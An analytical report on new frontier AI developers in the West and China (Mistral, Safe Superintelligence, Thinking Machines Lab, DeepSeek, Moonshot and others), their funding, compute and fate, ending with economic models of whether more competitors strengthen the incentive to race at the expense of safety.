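Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023 with open weights, but later releases were not always as open. In February 2024 the company kept the weights of the first Mistral Large private and sold access to the model, partly through Microsoft's cloud. The licence for Mistral Large 2 allowed free use only for research and other non-commercial purposes. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters. The company offered it as a preview on 6 October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead in open AI*, and published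 the weights three weeks later.

Mistral trained Large 4 on a modest 3,800 Nvidia chips, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Pierre Stock, a Mistral vice president, told Nolan that the company's cluster draws 10 megawatts (*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, 2026). At the speed of an H100, 3,800 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Mistral's chips are probably faster, because 10 megawatts is about 2,600 watts per chip, nearly twice what an H100 and its supporting equipment need. Even at three times the speed of an H100, the total would be less than a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4.

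The results are good for that amount of compute, but Mistral's claims about them need some qualification. Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, it scores 41 per cent against 40 for the Chinese model GLM-5.3. On a broader index of coding agents, Mistral calls the two effectively tied, although Large 4 uses 47 per cent fewer tokens per task. Stock also told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, yet Mistral's own announcement shows two Chinese models beating it on the Artificial Analysis cyber index, with 56 and 57 per cent against 51. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored about 61 per cent on Terminal-Bench, so the gap to the closed models is much larger than the differences among the open ones.

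Mistral's case for a European supplier became stronger in June 2026 when, Nolan reports, an American export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend its two most capable models for nearly three weeks. Stock says that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care ask above all for continuity, and that nobody can cut off access to a model whose weights are public. This is true of a model the customer has already downloaded, but customers also want a better model next year, and Mensch told Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* that Mistral can guarantee one only by continuing to train its own. Mistral therefore needs to continue its expensive training runs to keep its main sales argument.

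Mistral also depends on the United States more than its "sovereign" marketing suggests, because its data centres use Nvidia chips, whose export the US government can restrict, and several of its investors are American. The promise of sovereignty still attracts customers. Mistral's best model is far behind the leaders in general capability, but Mint reports that the company expects annual recurring revenue above $1 billion this year.

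### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he and other board members briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They promised a "straight shot" to superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. They said the company would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so that product schedules and short-term commercial pressure could not interfere with safety.

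Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion in its first two years, including $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026, Nvidia announced a "substantial investment" in the company without giving the amount. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* cites a Bloomberg figure of $5 billion, and a source gave Reuters the same figure (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). The company expects to have ten times its previous computing power within 12 months, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, but outsiders don't know how much it had before.

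Safe Superintelligence had mainly used TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Writing on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 余 (2026) points out in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that Nvidia's investment moved a prominent laboratory from a competitor's chips to Nvidia's. Nvidia says it decided to invest after getting unusual access to Safe Superintelligence's closely guarded research. This is the only outside assessment of the research so far, and Nvidia will presumably earn back some of its investment by selling chips to Safe Superintelligence.

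Sutskever has become less committed to the original straight-shot plan. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something before superintelligence. One reason was that development could take a long time. He estimated five to 20 years for AI that learns as well as a person. He had also come to think that people need to see powerful AI in use, because it is too hard to imagine otherwise. He said the company would release its system gradually even under the straight-shot plan.

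In the same conversation, Sutskever argued that $3 billion was less of a handicap than it seemed. He said larger developers spend much of their computing power on serving customers and much of their payroll on engineers and salespeople, which narrows the gap in research money. That is a fair point about small experiments, but it does not apply to a full-scale training run, which he now seems to want. When Nvidia invested, he said, according to Verdict, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up."

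Safe Superintelligence has not released anything yet. A rumoured launch in August 2026 did not happen, according to FutureSearch. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025 and, when Sutskever refused, hired Gross, a co-founder of the company and its chief executive at the time. Sutskever then took over as chief executive.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024 and announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 30 colleagues, many of them from OpenAI. The founders complained that only a few laboratories understood how to train the best models and that everyone else found these models hard to adapt to their own needs. Singh describes the lab's present aim as AI that "extends human will and judgement".

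Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in 2025, before it had a product. In March 2026 it agreed with Nvidia to deploy a gigawatt of computing capacity, as The Indian Express reports in *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. That would be a hundred times the capacity of the cluster on which Mistral trained Large 4.

Thinking Machines launched its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker lets customers fine-tune existing open-weight models, which means training them further on a chosen task. The customer supplies the data and the training instructions, and Thinking Machines runs the job on its own chips. To keep the cost low, Tinker adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The first models on offer came from Meta and Alibaba, so Thinking Machines could earn money from models that other developers had trained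 while it prepared its own.

Thinking Machines Lab lost at least three of its six co-founders within a year of its launch, before it finished that model. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The Indian Express reports that the company has since grown to about 200 employees.

The company released Inkling, its first full model, in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the training data as 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The rule of thumb puts the training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. Renting H100s for that run would have cost around $15 million. Even if the real figure was several times higher, the main run used only a small part of the $2 billion.

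For the later stages of training, Thinking Machines generated part of its early data with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from another entrant, Moonshot AI. It says its next model will not depend on such help. Entrants that publish their weights evidently make it cheaper for others to develop models.

The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reported that Inkling was behind the best Chinese open-weight models at its release. It was also weak on facts, answering 40 per cent of questions correctly on an Artificial Analysis knowledge test. In 63 per cent of the remaining cases it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, so it was wrong on about 38 per cent of all questions. This is a poor result for a model trained to match its confidence to its accuracy. The company sells fine-tuning, which may help with this problem when done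 on a customer's own documents.

### Companies that gave up

Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI, three language-model companies founded shortly before ChatGPT, gave up similar ambitions within five months of one another in 2024.

| Company | Founded | Raised before the deal | Counterparty and date | Reported payment | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | 2022 | about $1.5 billion | Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | AI services for businesses |
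| Adept | 2022 | about $415 million | Amazon, June 2024 | $330 million | software agents, with a much smaller team |
| Character.AI | 2021 | about $190 million | Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | chatbots that play characters, increasingly built on other developers' models |

In each of these deals, the large company paid for a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology rather than taking it over. The start-up used most of the money to pay its investors. Its founders and many of its researchers resigned and joined the large company. The start-up continued to exist, but without most of the people who could have trained its next model.

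A licence of this kind takes less time than a merger and may avoid a review by competition authorities. But in September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

The cost of training was the main reason at Adept, which said it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money for its models instead of building its product. Inflection had more money and had planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, but its chatbot, Pi, was free and competed directly with ChatGPT. The company had no obvious way to pay for its next model.

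Google reportedly paid almost three times the $1 billion at which investors had valued Character.AI in 2023. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, a founder of the company, who had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped to build. Shazeer is one of the inventors of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Character.AI had millions of users, so what Google would pay to rehire him probably mattered at least as much to the deal as the cost of chips.

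The four later companies faced the same pressures. Meta wanted to buy Safe Superintelligence but hired one of its founders instead, and Thinking Machines Lab lost three of its six founders. Both had the money to replace the people who left, which Adept could not easily have done. Money doesn't fully explain why they fared better, because Inflection had raised nearly as much as Thinking Machines Lab had raised by the time Tulloch left. Inflection was trying to win ordinary users from ChatGPT, whereas Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab sell mainly to organisations that want to run or adapt a model themselves, and Safe Superintelligence has no customers. xAI does compete with ChatGPT, but Musk has been willing to cover its losses.

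### Why it costs more to stay than to start

Researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. Axios reported in late 2025 that training a frontier model could soon cost close to $1 billion. Suppose a run cost $300 million in 2025. At the estimated growth rate, a run would cost $720 million in 2026 and about $1.7 billion in 2027. A company with $2 billion could pay for the first two runs but not all three, even if it spent nothing on salaries or failed experiments.

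Experiments cost more than the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work besides the final training of the models it released. An entrant can save some of this by copying published methods, but it learns them some months after the leaders did and still has to discover the unpublished ones itself.

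By June 2026 Mistral had raised about $4 billion, compared with $186 billion for OpenAI and $161 billion for Anthropic, according to PitchBook figures cited in ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд*. Mistral's September round, worth about $3.5 billion, brings its total to roughly one twenty-fifth of OpenAI's. Incumbents also have far more revenue to spend on the next training run.

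Large developers can also afford to pay much more for the same researcher and still profit. A researcher who makes training 1 per cent more efficient saves $100 million a year for a company that spends $10 billion on computing, but only $2 million for one that spends $200 million. A smaller company can offer shares instead, which may be worth a great deal if it succeeds, but each departure of a well-known researcher makes success less likely and the shares less attractive to the people who remain.

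A developer can survive these pressures by trailing the leaders, as Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab do, because matching last year's capability gets cheaper every year. Suppliers also have reasons to support new developers. Nvidia has invested in Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, probably in part because it would rather sell to many developers than depend on a few large ones, some of which design their own chips. This support may last only as long as Nvidia has money to spare and expects the smaller firms to become important customers.

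By a rough count, few of the new developers have achieved lasting growth. Nine well-known Western companies started between 2021 and early 2025 with plans to train large general-purpose models: Anthropic, Character.AI, Adept, Inflection, xAI, Mistral, Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Three abandoned those plans, xAI became part of a larger company, and Safe Superintelligence has not released a model. Of the four remaining independent companies with their own models, only Anthropic, which is older than ChatGPT, is now level with Google and OpenAI. The list leaves out many less famous companies, most of which have probably done worse.

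Microsoft's deal with Inflection removed one aspiring frontier developer from the field but helped create another with much more money. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's co-founder, took charge of a new AI division at Microsoft, which had relied on OpenAI for its largest models. In August 2025 the division presented MAI-1-preview, a large language model it had trained itself on about 15,000 H100s.

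## China's "hundred models" boom

By September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, China had at least 130 large language models. The brokerage CLSA counted them and put China's share of the world total at 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the United States. The Japan Times reported the figure along with a Tencent executive's remark about a "war of a hundred models". Colville's *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political language, records developers and entrepreneurs using the phrase as early as March 2023. They expected ruthless competition to leave only a few strong models. State media adopted the phrase to praise the industry.

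### Who entered

In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and ChatGPT appeared a month later. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese commentators asking why such breakthroughs weren't happening in China, five years after its government published a national AI plan. Colville attributes the rush of new models mainly to ChatGPT's popularity with Chinese users, which showed companies that the technology worked. This is stronger evidence than most Western cases provide that demonstrating a technology causes new developers to enter the field. Meta also made entry cheaper by publishing the weights of its Llama models, which many Chinese developers used to build their first systems.

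The incumbents Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei had trained language models before ChatGPT, and after its release they hurried to turn their research into products. Computer-vision companies joined them. SenseTime, which had grown by selling facial recognition, launched a chatbot in April 2023. These companies also supplied people to the start-ups. MiniMax's founder had been a vice-president at SenseTime, and a co-founder of the vision company Megvii became StepFun's chairman in January 2026, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026).

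In January 2025, TechNode described six start-ups, each worth more than $1 billion, as dominating the field. The Chinese press calls them the six tigers.

| Start-up | Founded | Founder | Large investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 2019 | researchers from Tsinghua University | Alibaba and Tencent |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Yan Junjie | Alibaba and Tencent |
| Baichuan | 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou | Alibaba and Tencent |
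| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google and Meta | Alibaba and Tencent |
| StepFun | 2023 | Jiang Daxin, formerly of Microsoft | Tencent |
| 01.AI | 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee, formerly of Google | Alibaba |

Zhipu and MiniMax are older than ChatGPT, and MiniMax released its first chat app, Glow, a month before ChatGPT came out. The other four companies started within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Baichuan released two open-weight models less than 100 days after its founding, which suggests that much of the method was already public.

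### Registration, subsidies and investors

Chinese companies must register AI tools that could have a significant effect on the public with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The first eight approved language models reached the public only in August 2023. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes the late start to heavy regulation, but Colville writes that loose oversight made it easy for companies to enter in early 2023. Both can be right, because the rules apply to offering a service to the public, and a company could hire staff, raise money and train a model while it waited for approval.

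Regulation also protected Chinese developers from foreign competition. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of the regulator's records up to April 2025, found only 19 foreign entries among 3,739. They belonged to 13 multinationals, including IKEA and KFC's Chinese operator, and nearly all supported the companies' existing businesses. American companies also stayed away for their own reasons. When OpenAI cut off Chinese developers' access in 2024, local companies offered those developers discounts to switch.

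Direct subsidies probably mattered less than this protected market. Meinhardt and colleagues find that government support has mostly created favourable conditions, for example by training engineers and helping to build computing infrastructure. Some local governments have also paid part of start-ups' computing bills. Trivium China estimates that organisations with ties to the state registered about 22 per cent of the tools, but it includes companies in which a state fund holds a small stake.

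Political pressure produced some models that had little to do with competing at the frontier. An entrepreneur cited by Colville said companies worried that having no model would make them look inactive. State-owned companies registered models for oil exploration, air travel and, in the case of the dairy producer Mengniu, nutritional advice. Trivium China found that most of the models it examined from these companies relied on technology partners.

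Alibaba and Tencent shaped the field more directly, since at least one of them invested in every tiger. Sharing these backers makes the six start-ups less independent of one another, although a minority stake does not give an investor control. Alibaba also gains customers for its cloud business. Moonshot reportedly secured access to about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI denies plans to file Hong Kong IPO in August*). If these are as fast as H100s, they could perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, some 16 times the estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. Alibaba would thus be helping a direct competitor of its own Qwen models to train much larger models.

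### Why the counts differ

Published counts of Chinese models range from about 100 to 971, and they do not rise steadily over time.

| Count | Date | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 130 | September 2023 | The Japan Times | large language models, without dozens of industry-specific versions |
| over 300 | end of 2023 | TechNode | all large models released, apparently including specialised ones |
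| about 100 | March 2024 | Colville | models that government statisticians thought substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT |
| 117 | 2024 | MERICS | models approved for public release |
| 971 | April 2025 | Trivium China | registered tools with "large model" in their names |

The increase from 130 to 300 within a few months probably reflects both new releases and a broader definition. The statisticians then set a minimum standard, which about a third of the 300 met. The number of approved models, 117, is close to that figure largely by coincidence, because approval depends on compliance with the rules and is a poor measure of capability. A modest chatbot can be approved, and the count excludes any strong model that its developer has not offered to the public.

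Trivium China's count of 971 register entries with "large model" in their names is the least useful number for counting developers. The regulator keeps two registers, an older one with 3,234 entries and a newer one for generative AI services with 505. At least 466 of the 971 must therefore come from the older register, which also includes simple tools such as generators of product pictures. Trivium China suspects that most of the 971 are lightly adapted copies of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta. One company can also register many tools, as Alibaba did with 66.

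Trivium China estimates that about 650 companies offered their tools to other businesses, which it takes as a rough sign of more advanced work. Far fewer train strong models from scratch. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues reported that more than a dozen Chinese organisations develop and openly release powerful models. That figure is the most relevant to claims about a crowded frontier, but it excludes developers that keep their models closed.

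### The shakeout

Investors began warning of a shakeout in September 2023, when the boom was less than a year old. In 2024 Alex Zhou of Qiming Venture Partners predicted that only a dozen Chinese developers would still be "top tier" by the end of the year (Deng, 2024, *China’s AI industry faces shakeout, leaving only a dozen top tier LLMs*). That July Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that the contest had wasted enormous resources, especially computing power. His complaint had merit because many of the models did much the same thing, but Baidu also stood to gain if its smaller rivals gave up.

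By then many developers were cutting prices to attract users. Alibaba could afford this because customers who use its models also rent its servers. Start-ups with no other business had to fund the discounts with investors' money. Free models from DeepSeek and Alibaba then gave weaker developers a reason to stop training their own, because they could adapt a better one at little cost.

Two of the six tigers, Baichuan and 01.AI, stopped competing in general-purpose models, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026). Baichuan turned to medicine and 01.AI to business software. Despite this change, 聯合新聞網's *月之暗面傳啟動港股IPO 最快第4季掛牌* reported in September 2026 that 01.AI was among the companies preparing to list on the stock market.

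Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By September, Zhipu had a market value of $66 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. DoNews attributes MiniMax's progress to overseas and consumer sales, and Zhipu's to systems that companies and government bodies run on their own equipment.

StepFun builds its models into phones and cars and says they run on more than 42 million devices. Device makers find it harder to change suppliers than app developers do, so this income may be steadier than income from selling access to a model online. 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that StepFun was preparing in June to file for a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of up to $12 billion. Its 2025 revenue was only about 500 million yuan, or roughly $70 million.

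Moonshot has focused on general-purpose models and plans to list in early 2027. It has closed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, and its annual recurring revenue has reached $1 billion, up from $300 million in June, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*.

Losing two out of six is the same rate as among the nine Western companies counted earlier, three of which gave up, though both groups are too small to support firm conclusions. New competitors have replaced the start-ups that left, so the number of serious developers has not yet clearly fallen. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other parts of the technology industry that are now developing their own models, apparently the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the games developer miHoYo.

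### DeepSeek

DeepSeek did not need Alibaba's or Tencent's money at first because Liang Wenfeng started it in 2023 as a side project of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which used computer models to choose its trades. Vanguard's *5 things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2026) notes that the fund already had a cache of powerful Nvidia chips. They included about 10,000 A100s, which High-Flyer had acquired before ChatGPT's release and before the export controls of October 2022. ChatGPT may therefore have influenced Liang's decision to start DeepSeek, but not the acquisition of those chips. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct help from the state.

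DeepSeek released V3, the model that made its later success possible, on 26 December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many separate blocks of parameters and a small network that selects a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

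DeepSeek's technical report gives the cost as $5.6 million. The company used 2.79 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with the export controls, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. The figure is credible because, at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the same number of operations would take about 2.3 million hours.

However, the $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for about two months. If each chip cost around $30,000, buying them would have cost about $60 million, more than ten times the reported training cost. A rental price spreads that expense over several years, but a company that buys its chips must pay upfront.

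R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek made it by training V3 further, mainly on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model attempted each problem many times, and the training algorithm made the patterns behind correct answers more likely. R1 learned to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek later put the cost of this stage at $294,000, excluding the cost of V3.

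R1 performed at about the level of leading American chatbots, and a week after its release Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any company in American history. Many commentators compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the entire budgets of American laboratories, which include the costs that DeepSeek's figure omits. A fairer comparison is with another training run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He was arguing for stricter export controls at the time, which gave him a reason to play down what DeepSeek had achieved with restricted chips. Even on his figure, V3 was several times cheaper, but it came out six months after Sonnet, when training methods had improved.

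DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. It was then the largest open-weight model and can run on Huawei's chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. DeepSeek made a 75 per cent discount on the Pro version permanent, which left it about 35 times cheaper per output token than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Running a model on Huawei's chips is easier than training one on them, and DeepSeek still depends on Nvidia. Vanguard relays a report in The Information, citing six people, that DeepSeek developed V4 with thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called it "farfetched".

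In June 2026 DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time, taking in more than $7.4 billion at a valuation of over $50 billion to fund research and more computing power. The amount raised was about 1,300 times the reported cost of training V3. Staying competitive was evidently expensive even for a company that had trained a model cheaply. Liang contributed about $3 billion himself and kept control, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most outside investors had to join a partnership that he manages and keep their stakes for five years, without voting rights. A state-backed AI fund had considered leading the round but ended up investing $150 million directly, with voting rights.

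DeepSeek's success has also brought it closer attention from the Chinese and US governments. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September that China's internet regulator was investigating whether the two companies had passed sensitive user data to Anthropic's models. In October, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek's products, citing the risk that data would reach China, according to The Straits Times' *China opposes ban on use of DeepSeek by US government agencies*.

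### Predicting which entrant will matter

TechNode's account of the six tigers, published eleven days before DeepSeek released R1, did not include DeepSeek. The company would not have stood out on most simple indicators either. It had three entries in the regulator's records in April 2025, while the games company NetEase had 37. It had raised no venture capital, and Liang was much less famous than Kai-Fu Lee.

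DeepSeek was also not alone in training models cheaply. Lee said that 01.AI had trained Yi-Lightning on 2,000 chips in a month and a half. That is about 2.2 million chip-hours, slightly less than V3 took, although the chips may have differed. 01.AI's models ranked above all other Chinese models on a popular leaderboard in 2024, but the company stopped training its largest models within months.

Some evidence did point to DeepSeek. Zhou had said in 2024 that a developer needed a cluster of 10,000 chips, and High-Flyer had one. DeepSeek had also published its V2 model in May 2024, at a price so low that larger companies cut theirs. Meinhardt and colleagues note that keen analysts were already following the company, although it did not feature in the wider American debate. Still, several larger Chinese companies had at least as many chips and had published good models. An observer using these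 signs could have put DeepSeek on a list of perhaps ten companies, but would have struggled to single it out.

Moonshot was almost as hard to predict. Better-known companies overshadowed it until it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Investors valued it at about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 and at almost twelve times as much by October 2026. By then its best model was 14 points ahead of DeepSeek's on the Artificial Analysis index. Investors have strong reasons to judge such companies correctly and often have more information than the public, yet they had to revise their estimate this much within a year.

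Trivium China calls DeepSeek "more of an inevitability than an anomaly", given how many Chinese companies were competing. With a dozen or more capable developers, at least one was likely to surprise the rest of the world soon, though this is easy to say in hindsight and nothing guaranteed a success as large as R1. An incumbent or regulator that watches only the best-funded start-ups will probably miss the next one too. Large chip clusters and detailed technical papers are better signs than funding, but they would still leave about ten companies to watch.

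## Whether more competitors strengthen the incentive to race

The claim that an incumbent races harder against ten possible rivals than against two depends on four premises. Being first must be far more valuable than being second. Moving faster must reduce safety. A disaster must harm every developer, including any that held back. And a new firm must be close enough to the front for the others to take it seriously.

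If all four are true, a developer that slows down gives up part of its chance at a large prize and is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Each new competitor then seems to make caution less worthwhile, because someone else is more likely to be the one who wins the prize or causes the disaster.

Economists and philosophers have turned this reasoning into formal models. In most of these models, two competitors take more risks than one, but results differ on whether adding a third or a tenth makes matters worse. The models show which assumptions the claim depends on, but finding out how real developers behave requires experiments and evidence from the industry.

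### What being first is worth

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe several ways an early release can bring a lasting advantage. Users' questions and corrections provide data for improving the model, which attracts more users. A better model also helps the developer's engineers build the next one. And customers whose assistant has learned their habits find it harder to switch. The data advantage may be weak, however. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci note that other economists argue it fades when rivals can get similar data or when extra data soon stops helping.

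Leads in this industry do not seem to have lasted long so far. In the October 2026 standings, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were within two points of each other, almost four years after ChatGPT gave OpenAI a large head start. But the incentive to race depends on what developers expect, and they may expect a future lead to last longer, especially if AI takes over much of the work of building AI.

Choi and colleagues model two firms that each have a new AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it first and release it later. Suppose a safe product earns 1 in each period for a firm with the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its maker 1 in damages, and each product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. Suppose also that testing always shows whether a product is safe. Releasing an untested product then loses 0.10 on average in the first period (0.45 −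 0.55), so two firms that decided jointly would test first.

A firm that releases first keeps most of the market later, provided that both products turn out to be safe. If it keeps 90 per cent instead of an equal half, and the products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, the head start is worth 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. This is more than the expected loss, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the first mover keeps only 60 per cent, the head start is worth 0.045 and both firms wait. If the head start is worth between 0.05 and 0.10, a firm releases early only if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out.

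The first premise is therefore essential in this model, because whether the two firms race or wait depends on how much of the market the first to enter keeps. The model has only two firms, so it can't be used to predict what a third would change, and "entry" in it means releasing a product early, not founding a company.

### Whether speed costs safety

Some evidence for the second premise comes from other industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which an international panel of experts prepared for governments, cites theory and studies on markets with high fixed costs, low costs per additional customer and strong network effects. Firms in such markets tend to spend too little on safety when competition is intense. Some early airlines, for example, had thin profit margins after paying for their aircraft and cut corners on safety to keep fares low. Frontier developers have a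 similar cost structure, because they pay for training before they have any customers for the model. The report also warns that a few very powerful companies might take excessive risks because critical sectors depend on them, so it does not simply favour a smaller field.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

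When an existing laboratory splits, as when OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, it is reasonable to assume a fixed pool of resources. That assumption is less accurate for money, because much of the $23 billion that investors gave the 29 neolabs would probably not have gone to OpenAI or Google otherwise. The supply of experienced researchers and advanced chips is closer to fixed, at least over a year or two.

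In the same model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend part of the extra money on safety, but beyond a certain number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. An investor who gives a new developer several billion dollars changes both the number of firms and the resources of the average firm, and these changes may have opposite effects.

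The second premise also holds only if developers learn something useful in the time they gain by going slower. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world for longer to systems that are already dangerous. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong this exposure. In Gan's calibration, developers would then have no reason to slow down even if they all acted together.

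### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

The third premise may not count against racing, because even a firm that fears a disaster can prefer building AGI itself to letting a rival build it. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent whoever builds it. Building AGI is then worth −20 on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200), while letting a rival build it is worth −80. A firm that expects a rival to succeed would therefore rather build it first, although it would prefer that nobody built it.

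Making the catastrophe worse does not change this choice. If the loss is 400 instead of 200, the two outcomes are worth −100 and −160, and being first is still better by 60. *The Suicide Region* (2025), which analyses the race as a decision about when to invest, concludes that the race will stop only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin. It also derives how large a developer's private liability must be before waiting becomes worthwhile again.

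Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues link this kind of race to the number of firms. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which the expected value is negative but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. The critical level presumably depends on the prize and the chance of catastrophe, and nobody can measure either well enough to say whether today's field has passed it.

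Firms behave differently if a disaster mainly harms whoever causes it. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm pays damages only for its own product and can withdraw an unsafe one. A firm that waits can learn from its rival's failure, and may then have the market to itself. If the products are similar and testing is unreliable, both firms may wait for the other to go first. Fewer firms then release early than would maximise their joint profit, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry.

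Insufficient entry is bad for the firms but often good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would do great harm to society, the public is best off if neither firm releases early, at least if the later period counts for no more than the first. They also find that as the products become more likely to be unsafe, the firms first race, then wait for each other, and finally would not release early even without competition. Firms are therefore most likely to race when the risk seems moderate.

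Fear of disaster does restrain a firm to the extent that its own haste makes the disaster more likely. The example above left this out by fixing the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent. When haste affects the risk, more competitors can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to race.

### Adding teams to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

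A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is low, a team can overtake nearly any rival by dropping its precautions.

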